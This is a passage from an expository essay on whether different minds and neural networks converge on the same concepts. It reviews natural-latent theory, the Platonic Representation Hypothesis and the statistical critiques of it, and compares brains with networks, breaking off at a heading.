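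More copies of the toss would solve Alice's problem. If each observation contained 25 noisy copies, a majority vote would be wrong about three times in 1,000, and less than 0.04 bits of uncertainty would remain. Wentworth and Lorell similarly advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as two observations of 500 rolls instead of 1,000 separate observations. A hidden quantity becomes a natural latent when it is repeated often enough in the world and observers see enough of the world at once to detect it.

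### Nearly the same predictions

The theorem starts from the claim that aliens will share our predictions, the one claim that survived the objections to a universal science. The theorem requires less than a shared science, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Rescher's objection that aliens would ask different questions therefore limits how many concepts the theorem covers, but does not undermine it where the questions overlap. A species in a dark ocean could know nothing of planets and still agree with us about the pressure in two parts of a tank.

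Two minds that learned from different samples will always differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, showed that slight differences can matter a great deal. Suppose a cable carries a message of one million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output always equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and puts out random noise. Each allows one chance in 2⁵⁰, about one in a million billion, that the other is right.

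Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob has nothing to explain and so needs no latent. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that agents with similar predictions have similar natural latents, but the cable example rules out any general result of that kind with this measure.

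Commenters pointed out that Alice and Bob hardly live in similar worlds, even if they are similar by that measure. Their disagreement would also be short-lived, since a single message arriving intact would be enough evidence to overcome Bob's odds of 2⁵⁰ to one. So the example seems a bigger problem for the proof than for the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell also found another way to construct latents that keeps the mismatch within a limit, although they call the limit mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

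In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in a class of neural networks that includes many image classifiers and language models. We can picture such a network's final activation for an input as an arrow, and the network has another arrow for each possible answer. The better the input's arrow lines up with an answer's arrow, the higher the probability the network assigns to that answer. If two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their arrows are varied enough to use every dimension, a single linear transformation (some combination of rotating, stretching and skewing) turns one network's arrows into the other's.

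This no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose one network's arrow for "cat" lies next to its arrow for "dog", while another's lies next to "lorry". Each network places pictures of cats to match its own "cat" arrow, so both recognise cats equally well. Lengthening the answers' arrows makes both networks more confident and shrinks the difference between their predictions towards zero, but the arrangements stay as different as before. The predictions differ in which wrong answer is the next most likely, and a confident network gives all wrong answers almost no probability.

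Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that some that performed about equally well had substantially different representations. They then defined a stricter measure of how close two networks are. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities the networks assign to each answer, so differences between very unlikely answers count too. Networks that are close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer to each other by this measure and to have more similar representations.

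This does not refute Wentworth and Lorell, who ask only whether one latent contains the information in another. Both imagined networks contain the information that a picture shows a cat. But a researcher who tried to convert one network's representations into the other's with a simple transformation would fail, even though the networks give nearly identical answers.

### Dividing the world into parts

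Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same *X*₁ and *X*₂. The 2023 reviewers objected that there may be several reasonable ways to divide it, and that the choice can determine whether a natural latent exists.

Suppose two particles in a long tube are always near the same end, and each jitters independently. If we observe their two positions, the end they are near is approximately a natural latent, because we can tell the end from either position and nothing else connects the particles. But physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. We can tell the end from the midpoint, but the distance gives no information about it. If the jitters follow bell curves of equal width, the midpoint and distance are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. The natural latent has disappeared because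 we described the same particles with different variables.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Influences travel through space from one place to the next, and an animal's senses respond to what is nearby, so a mind would have little reason to mix distant parts of the world together. One reviewer wasn't persuaded, since physicists routinely calculate centres of mass. I find Wentworth's reply convincing about where minds start, but less convincing about where a long scientific tradition might end up.

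Location alone doesn't determine the size of the parts. We can estimate the temperature of a gas from any portion that contains a great many molecules, but we can learn very little about it from the speed of one molecule. The microscopic inhabitants of Keaton's Planet Q, who feel single atoms, would not find temperature in each observation. They could still discover it, but only if they thought to average over many atoms.

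Even if agents agreed on how to divide up the world, they would not automatically be able to communicate. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world, and that this is hard. This is Kukla's selection problem again. Quine's problem also remains, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are the same latent under the theorem.

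### Concepts that are not natural latents

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if they share something that each reveals completely and are otherwise independent. These conditions are demanding, and some of our most basic concepts, such as the number three, seem not to meet them. If a rug, a jumper and a bottle are lying on the floor, nobody can tell from the rug alone that there are three things. If we instead see a flock of sheep at dusk and again at dawn, each sighting reveals how many sheep there are, but it also reveals their sizes and markings, so the natural latent would have to include all of that, with the number as only a small part. The theorem therefore gives less support to arithmetic, the idea that designers of messages to aliens trust most, than to temperature.

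*Abstractions are not Natural* objects more generally that minds share concepts because the minds are similar, not because of anything in the world. It argues that two systems will converge on the same concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits on memory and computing power, and goals. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a person who has never seen a laptop won't have the concept of one.

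To show how limits and goals shape concepts, the essay imagines a game on a board of 36 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the board and flips pixels, scoring points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for every pixel and do without any concepts. A program that has to be short would do better to treat "top half" and "bottom half" as categories. If the scoring instead rewarded white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, the short program would need the concepts "rim" and "middle", even though the board hadn't changed.

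According to the essay, if the hypothesis holds only for minds that are alike in all four ways, it is close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Wentworth replied in the comments and conceded only one of the four points, that minds must live in mostly the same environment. Differences in senses can be overcome, Wentworth argued, because people cannot see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful once their technology was advanced enough. Wentworth accepted that finding minds with different limits and goals that failed to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the minds were under pressure to develop fairly general abilities and did develop them. A simpler agent might use only some of the natural concepts.

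It makes sense to limit the hypothesis to sufficiently general minds, since a tarantula's failure to grasp the concept of Bulgaria is little evidence about whether that concept is natural. But the limit also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Defenders could always explain a failure to converge by saying that one of the minds wasn't general enough, unless they specify in advance how much generality is required. SETI can count on aliens having only one ability, building a transmitter, and no one knows whether a mind that can do that is general enough.

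The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it looks. If the pixels start out in random colours, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so there is nothing for a natural latent to explain. As one commenter argued, "top half" comes from the scoring rules, not the board. The same commenter imagined putting both players on one board, where each would have to predict the other's moves and "rim" would become useful even to the player who earns nothing from it. This supports the claim that minds converge on natural concepts, but it weakens the claim that human concepts are natural, because the game shows that a goal can make a concept useful when nothing in the surroundings singles it out. Many human concepts may be like that, in which case an alien would have to study us to learn them.

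Other critics have focused on how much the mathematics achieved. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* credits Wentworth with fine intuitions but calls the technical ideas behind the hypothesis unimpressive. The 2023 reviewers complained that the early theorems described only what survives as distance grows without limit. A gear's rotation matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so a theory of infinite distances would miss nearly every concept we care about. Wentworth admitted underestimating how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. The 2025 theorem largely answers this complaint, since it applies to two ordinary observations and specifies how much error to expect.

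The reviewers also objected that two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis, Wentworth had not run a major test. In 2021, the project aimed to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could find the natural concepts in any environment so that researchers could compare them with human ones. Wentworth answered that there had been some small experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, and that it made little sense to measure before knowing what to measure. That is a fair defence of doing theory first, but it also means that support for the third claim has come mainly from other people's experiments on whether networks learn similar representations, and those experiments were not designed to look for natural latents.

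### Convergence without natural concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, argues that most of those experiments fit a weaker claim equally well. It compares concepts to the shapes of animals. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs separately evolved nearly the same body because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because the shark's shape depends on having a backbone. The essay suggests that minds will likewise converge when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, but that the result may depend on some feature of their design that we haven't noticed.

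The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that aliens would share more of our concepts the more their circumstances resemble ours. Any species living under our physics should arrive at arithmetic, geometry, cause and effect, and something like our concept of an object. Aliens of about our size, living in similar surroundings, should also have concepts like liquid, container, path and tool. Only aliens who had studied Earth would have the concepts of apples, money and promises.

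The essay's best evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but someone who knows how it works can add faint noise that makes it confidently label an apple a toaster, though people still see an apple. Its concept of an apple therefore differs from ours outside normal photographs. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers when shown the same picture at several resolutions. These were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, making the classifier mistake an elephant for a dinosaur required turning the elephant green and adding spikes. Both kinds of classifier learned from photographs, so the difference in their concepts must have come from their design and training. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Wentworth's hypothesis, which holds that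 the environment almost entirely determines which concepts a system learns.

One commenter doubted that the two hypotheses differ, because the most important pressures, to predict accurately and to save time and memory, apply to practically every mind. Concepts that depend only on those pressures would then be as universal as Wentworth's hypothesis requires. The classifiers suggest that these pressures aren't enough to produce shared concepts, since the ordinary classifiers also had to predict accurately with limited resources and still learned a different concept of an apple. But their task was narrow, so Wentworth could reply that they were not general enough to count. An experiment to decide between the hypotheses would have to put very capable systems with different designs and goals in the same environment, then check whether their concepts still agree on inputs chosen to make them disagree.

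## Whether neural networks converge on the same representations

A modest version of that experiment is already possible, because some networks learn only from pictures and others only from text. The two kinds also differ in design and training goals. If both still treat the same things as similar to each other, one possible explanation is that the pictures and text depict the same world.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging on the same representations. They hypothesized that representations grow more alike as networks become more capable, because all the networks model the same reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with the training data as the shadows. Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct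 AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

Huh and colleagues make a stronger claim than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The theorem's conclusion holds if someone could calculate Alice's concept from Bob's model, however Bob arranges it. Huh and colleagues expect the arrangements themselves to become the same.

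### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks' representations by checking whether both place the same items close together. They don't compare activations number by number, because each network can store the same information in different neurons. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's *k* closest items that the two representations have in common, averaged over all items.

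An imaginary example uses five captioned photographs of animals and sets *k* to 2. The vision model places animals near each other based mostly on how they look. The language model places pets near pets and dangerous animals near dangerous animals.

| Item | Closest two in the vision model | Closest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
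| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, shark | ½ |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, goldfish | ½ |
| Shark | goldfish, wolf | wolf, goldfish | 1 |
| Goldfish | shark, cat | cat, dog | ½ |

The average is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. Two models picking at random would score 0.5 on average, because each had to pick two animals out of only four.

Huh and colleagues ran this test with *k* = 10 on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, giving the pictures to five kinds of vision model and the captions to three families of language model. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The score reached 0.16, which means that an item's two lists of ten shared about 1.6 entries on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues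 left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that among 78 vision models, those that could solve more of 19 tasks also represented images more similarly to one another. The researchers also arranged colours in space according to how often pairs of them occur near each other in photographs. The result roughly matched the arrangement that language models had learned from text, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

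The choice of measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" matters for the work that followed. The paper first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between items, and found only a very weak trend. It then compared each item's nearest neighbours instead, partly because exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates may not be important. That's a sensible reason, but the hypothesis is about whole representations, and its main evidence was about which items are closest to each other.

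### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. The first is having many tasks. A network that only tells cats from lorries could rely on fur, wheels or whether there is a road in the picture. Each further task rules out some of these options, so fewer representations work for a network that performs many tasks. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, small networks may be unable to reach it and will end up with different approximations, while large ones will all reach it. The third is a bias towards simple solutions. A large network could fit its data in countless ways, but training tends to favour the simple ones, of which there are fewer.

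The second cause assumes that there is a single best representation. Of the two image classifiers, one placed "cat" next to "dog" and the other placed it next to "lorry", yet they made almost the same predictions, so accuracy alone would not show which representation is better. Simplicity might, but what counts as simple in training can be strange. In the networks that learned clock arithmetic, the pressure to keep weights small led them to use every available circle when one would have been enough.

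They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and every event produces exactly one picture and one piece of text, from which the event could be recovered. A network learns to judge whether two observations came from around the same time. The ideal network of this kind makes the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

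log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of finding the two close together. If rain and umbrellas each make up a tenth of all observations, and a nearby pair is "rain, then umbrella" 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5. It is 5 for the pictures and 5 for the words, because each word stands for exactly one picture. Both networks therefore end up with the same similarities.

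The proof needs a one-to-one match that real pictures and text don't have. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks will agree only as far as their inputs share information, and in a preliminary test more detailed captions raised the scores. Alexei Efros, a former adviser to three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained much the same information by design, and that people visit art museums because reading the catalogue is not enough.

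Another objection is philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations line up but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that representations can't converge to the statistical model of reality because that model is not itself a representation. For someone interpreting networks, this is a dispute about wording, since it would be enough for the networks to converge with each other.

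### Similarity by chance

The next objection was statistical and concerned what similarity score two unrelated networks would get. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić describes starting with two random models that have never seen any data and asking why a measure should find them similar at all. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, one related to the networks' width and the other to their depth.

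Width affects measures such as CKA that depend on all the similarities at once. Compare a layer of *d*ₓ units in one network with a layer of *d*ᵧ units in another, using *n* items. If the networks are unrelated, a unit in one should have no correlation with a unit in the other. With a limited number of items there will be a little by luck, and its square averages 1/(*n* − 1) for standardised units. There are *d*ₓ × *d*ᵧ pairs of units, so the expected total is

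*d*ₓ · *d*ᵧ / (*n* − 1)

With 1,024 items, two layers of 100 units give a total of about 10, and two layers of 4,000 units give about 15,600. CKA divides this total by a measure of how similar each network's activations are to themselves, which grows more slowly as the layers widen. For pure noise in two layers of equal width *d*, the resulting score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), so two unrelated narrow layers score 0.09 and two unrelated wide ones score 0.80. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures, but width still inflates the score.

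Neighbour scores hardly suffer from this. Each of an item's *k* neighbours in one network has a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among its *k* neighbours in an unrelated one, so the expected score is

*k* / (*n* − 1)

With *k* = 10 and 1,024 items this is just under 0.01, whatever the width.

Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A network of 12 layers and one of 24 have 288 pairs, while networks of 24 and 60 have 1,440. With more pairs, the best match will score higher by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both errors make similarity appear to grow with size.

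Gröger and colleagues correct for this by null calibration. They shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a frog, and compute the score again. Any similarity left after shuffling is luck. They repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

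(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

where *s* is the original score, and it is zero if *s* falls below τ. An original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When the reported number is the best of many layer pairs, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and pick out the best pair afresh each time, so that the threshold includes the luck of choosing.

They then repeated the Wikipedia test with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which finds the best fit between two clouds of points, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were close but not on how close they were.

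Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs they represent as close to each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks with the same overall arrangement of representations would also have the same neighbours.

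### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Ten items out of 1,024 is a broad definition of "local". If the collection contains only a few cars, the closest items to a car will be the other cars and perhaps a lorry, and any two competent models will agree on them. In a collection with thousands of cars, only a few can be among the ten closest, and the models might differ on which. The closest items might be cars photographed from the same angle for a vision model, and captions that mention the same make for a language model.

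Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as starting points but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. With *k* = 10, the score for the language model OpenLLaMA and the widely used vision model DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This means that an item's two lists of ten neighbours shared an average of about 1.35 entries in the small collection and 0.08 in the large one. With *k* = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

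A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance would give in so large a collection. Koepke and colleagues reply that the comparison with chance isn't the issue, because two identical representations would agree perfectly at any collection size. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the large collection doesn't make every pair of models disagree. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection by always using the nearest 1 per cent of items, the score for pictures and text stayed about the same.

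The agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is largely the same as what Koepke and colleagues call coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent, which could be a small neighbourhood or a broad category, depending on what else is in the collection.

The evidence that agreement grows with ability also looked weaker. With a million items and *k* = 10, stronger language models no longer showed clearly higher agreement, though they did when the test used the nearest 1 per cent of items. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, many newer than those of 2024. On benchmarks of scientific questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the newer models kept improving, but their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to predicting ordinary text, the old trend partly continued. The vision models in this comparison did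 not improve along with the language models, so better vision models might still raise agreement.

Poor captions might explain the gap between pictures and text, since "a red car" leaves out nearly everything in the photograph. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped at first, but the gains stopped by 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision models. The figure was 83 to 92 per cent with CKA, a similarity measure that mostly reflects the few broadest differences between items.

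Koepke and colleagues interpret this as shared categories with different organisation inside them, but one of their own results complicates that interpretation. When they ranked only pairs within the same category, agreement between vision and text models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between vision models, a higher share than for the full ranking. The models evidently agree to some extent on which dogs of one breed resemble each other, but not enough to pick the same ten closest matches from millions.

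### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure based on neighbours with global measures based on distances. If only the local measure showed convergence, the reason could be either that it was local or that it ignored distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors.

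You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used minimum spanning trees. If each item is a town, a minimum spanning tree is the network of roads that connects all the towns with the shortest total length. For *n* towns, it has *n* − 1 roads. They built a tree from each model's distances and, for each pair of models, counted the roads that appeared in both trees, ignoring their lengths. On the 1,024 Wikipedia items, all 204 pairs of models shared more roads than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

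Next they gave a shared road or a shared neighbour less credit if the models disagreed about its length. The credit is

exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ)

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two lengths, after rescaling each model's distances to a common standard, and τ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the credit is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and practically zero for τ = 0.01. As they tightened the tolerance through those three values, the neighbour score kept 86, then 39, then 6 per cent of its original level. The tree score kept 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent. The growth with model size faded too, locally and globally alike.

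Some of that decline is automatic, because a stricter test always gives lower scores. The percentages are roughly what we'd get if the disagreement in the lengths of shared links averaged 15 to 20 per cent. That error would be tolerable for towns on a map, but it may be serious in a representation with thousands of dimensions. Unrelated items there tend to lie at nearly equal distances from each other, and 15 per cent can be a large part of the difference between the distance to a close neighbour and the distance to an unrelated item.

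### How far the results conflict

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders these tests by strictness. If two models agree on every distance, they agree on the order of the distances from shortest to longest. If they agree on that order, they have the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree. Neither implication works in reverse. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one model could be 1, 4 and 9 in another, which preserves the order and every neighbour but not the distances. Neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other, so the tests form a branching order that mathematicians call a lattice. The original hypothesis is at the top of the lattice, where all distances agree, but its evidence came from comparing neighbours, which is near the bottom.

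This removes some of the conflict, because two models can pass the neighbour test and fail the distance test without either result being wrong.

Shi and colleagues trace the drop Koepke reported at least partly to scale. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the same score tests finer distinctions. They measured this on collections of captioned photographs ranging from 256 items to 16,384. The typical score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third each time the collection doubled, while the score expected by chance halved. For two vision models, the score fell by about 14 per cent per doubling, and for language models of the same design that started from different random weights, it barely changed.

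That explanation is correct but barely weakens the argument of Koepke and colleagues, who had already noted that enlarging the collection makes the test finer. A finer test would not lower the scores of models that agreed on fine distinctions, and the identically designed language models show that such agreement is possible. The "partly scale" explanation identifies the level of detail at which models disagree, but the disagreement is still real.

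The criticism of the spanning trees is more serious. A tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because every item must be connected and no other link from it is shorter. In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two trees had in common. The remaining links, which connect one cluster to another, did match more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the study did not establish that this agreement grows with model size. The global convergence reported by You and colleagues therefore mostly repeats the convergence of nearest neighbours.

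The main disagreement is over whether the overall arrangement of representations converges. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed most of the trend in CKA, but Shi and colleagues showed that the calibration itself can make a trend disappear. Imagine a middle layer that scores 0.50 where chance would give 0.10, and a last layer that scores 0.48 where chance would give 0.45. The calibration compares the best real score, 0.50 from the middle layer, with a threshold near 0.45, which is the highest score from shuffled data and comes from the last layer. The calibrated score is about 0.09, although the middle layer would score 0.44 if calibrated alone. If larger models have layers with higher chance levels, their calibrated scores can fall even when the real match is just as good.

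In the LLaMA family, calibrating the best layer pair changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, using the middle or the last, the calibrated trend stayed positive in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, though their own evidence is also limited. Two of the four families had only three model sizes. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the LLaMA trend, contrary to their prediction.

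The neighbour trend is also less solid than Gröger's calibration makes it look. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme activation values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out that step and used the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, the correlation between the neighbour score and model size went from 0.84 to −0.92. The trend is weak evidence for a claim about the structure of reality because it depends so heavily on how researchers prepare the numbers.

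Shi and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, two networks with different training goals can learn the same order of distances and differ only in how they stretch the scale, as in the example of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 9. An interpreter translating between them could easily undo this stretching. But in real vision and language models, allowing for it explained almost none of the mismatch left after a straight-line rescaling. The mismatch remains because the models differ in which pairs are closer together, which no change of scale can correct.

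### What carrying a concept across would take

A researcher who has found a representation of "vehicle" in a vision model can expect to find a similar one in a language model. In all the studies, vision and language models shared broad categories. If a concept covers at least 1 per cent of a varied collection, most of the items it groups together in one model are likely to be grouped together in the other.

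Many of the concepts that matter in an AI system are finer than broad categories. "Kill humans" and "don't kill humans" have the same subject and almost the same words, so a map of broad categories would put them side by side. Two models could match perfectly at that level and still differ in which sentence they represent as a plan, so matching categories are not enough to translate this distinction from one model to the other.

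Two networks can record the same information and still have a low neighbour score. Suppose both record the make of a car and the direction it faces. If one gives direction ten times the weight of make, a car's nearest neighbours will be cars facing the same way. If the other does the reverse, they will be cars of the same make. With enough cars, the two lists of neighbours could have almost nothing in common. Yet a researcher could use a simple formula to read both facts from either network, and could translate between the networks by changing the weights. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models each have a consistent fine structure that the other doesn't match. Some of that mismatch may come from different weighting, and some from information that one model lacks, but researchers can't distinguish the two using neighbour scores.

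Convergence therefore has to be tested for each particular concept. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) compares models through the concepts that sparse autoencoders extract from them. It assumes that each observation comes from a few active concepts in a larger shared set, and notes that most recent methods for aligning models or extracting concepts implicitly assume a shared source of this kind. Such methods can be useful for translating between models, but because they assume a shared set of concepts, their success is weaker evidence that the set exists.

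Even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't show what their shared concept is about. Two networks that both mistake horses in bad light for dogs would score well on measures of alignment, whether the concept represents dogs or "dogs or horses in bad light". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that such measures can't solve this disjunction problem, because what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. The paper uses Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history of using it. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view, Swampman's states would come to represent things only as he learned from successes and failures.

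To map one network's representation of "dog" onto another's, a researcher would therefore fit a conversion on items that both networks have processed, test it on cases where it is likely to fail, and check that altering the converted part of the second network's activation changes its answers about dogs. This takes more work than computing a similarity score, but it tests whether the conversion finds a representation that the second network uses to answer questions about dogs.

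Networks that learned from the same kind of data are the easiest to compare. Two language models still shared many of their nearest neighbours among 15 million items, which is consistent with vec2vec's ability to translate between text models without paired examples. Comparing vision models with language models is harder, and most tests rely on pictures that someone has already matched with captions, which is help that a SETI researcher wouldn't have.

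## Whether brains and networks share representations despite different senses and needs

Comparing a network with a brain is a harder test of convergence than comparing it with another network, because a human brain develops in a body that has to eat, move and get on with other people, and it isn't trained to label millions of photographs. If brains and networks still represent the same things as similar, that strengthens the case for concepts that any mind would find. Where they differ, the body and its needs may be the reason.

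### Comparing a brain with a network

To compare a brain with a network, researchers show a person photographs or sentences and record the brain's response, often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They then give the network the same material and record its activations. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) uses the two standard ways of comparing the results.

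Researchers can compare a brain with a network using linear prediction or representational similarity analysis. In linear prediction, they fit a formula that predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations, then test it on pictures they didn't use for fitting. In representational similarity analysis, they calculate how different the brain's responses to each pair of pictures are, do the same for the network's activations, and correlate the two lists of differences. A hundred pictures give 4,950 pairs. Linear prediction is more forgiving, because the fitted formula can give little weight to network features the brain lacks and more weight to those the two share.

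Neither method can give a perfect score, since the same person's recorded response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of the repeatable part of the response would get. If the score is a correlation and the researchers average *n* viewings of each picture, the ceiling is

√( *S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*) )

where *S* is the variance of the repeatable response and *N* is the variance of the noise in a single viewing. If the noise has three times the variance of the repeatable response, the ceiling is 0.5 for one viewing and 0.71 for the average of three. A model that scores 0.5 against that average has reached about 71 per cent of the ceiling.

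Nobody can observe the repeatable response directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated viewings agree. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual methods underestimate it in various settings. For example, if a person's state of mind changes how strongly they respond from one viewing to the next, some methods count that change as noise. Low estimates make networks look more like brains than they are. An estimate of 0.6 instead of 0.71 would make the same model appear to have reached 83 per cent of the ceiling.

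### What brains and networks have in common

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey. It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain recordings of people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed their captions. Models that did better on standard benchmarks also matched the brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models. In the models tracked during training, the match with the brain improved before performance did. Shen and colleagues interpret these results as convergent evolution, like that of eyes.

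Model size alone could produce part of the 0.89 correlation. Shen and colleagues measured the match with CKA, and wide layers inflate CKA scores. Their language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models usually have both wider layers and better benchmark scores.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used linear prediction instead and also found that better-performing vision models matched the brain better. These models also tended to agree more with each other. In higher visual areas, such as one that responds strongly to pictures of bodies, the typical model reached up to about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling.

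In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) investigated what the models' representations have in common. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and measured which photographs each model represented similarly. They then broke down each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals and low values for everything else, while another might do the same for red things. To measure how widely models shared a dimension, they matched it with its closest counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement, after correcting for chance. The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54.

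Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a region that helps them recognise objects. The correlation across the 162 models was 0.74. These models were also better at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76. Both correlations measure how closely sharing tracked predictive success across models, not how accurate the predictions were. When Mahner and colleagues used only the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions, they predicted 42 per cent of people's choices. The other half predicted 37 per cent, and guessing would predict 33 per cent.

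People also found the shared dimensions much easier to interpret. Volunteers looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values on a dimension and tried to say what the pictures had in common. They found no common object or appearance 78 per cent of the time for the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent for the most shared. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities. This is a mixed result for interpretability, since people may most easily understand the part of a network that it shares with other networks and with us.

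### How closely one brain matches another

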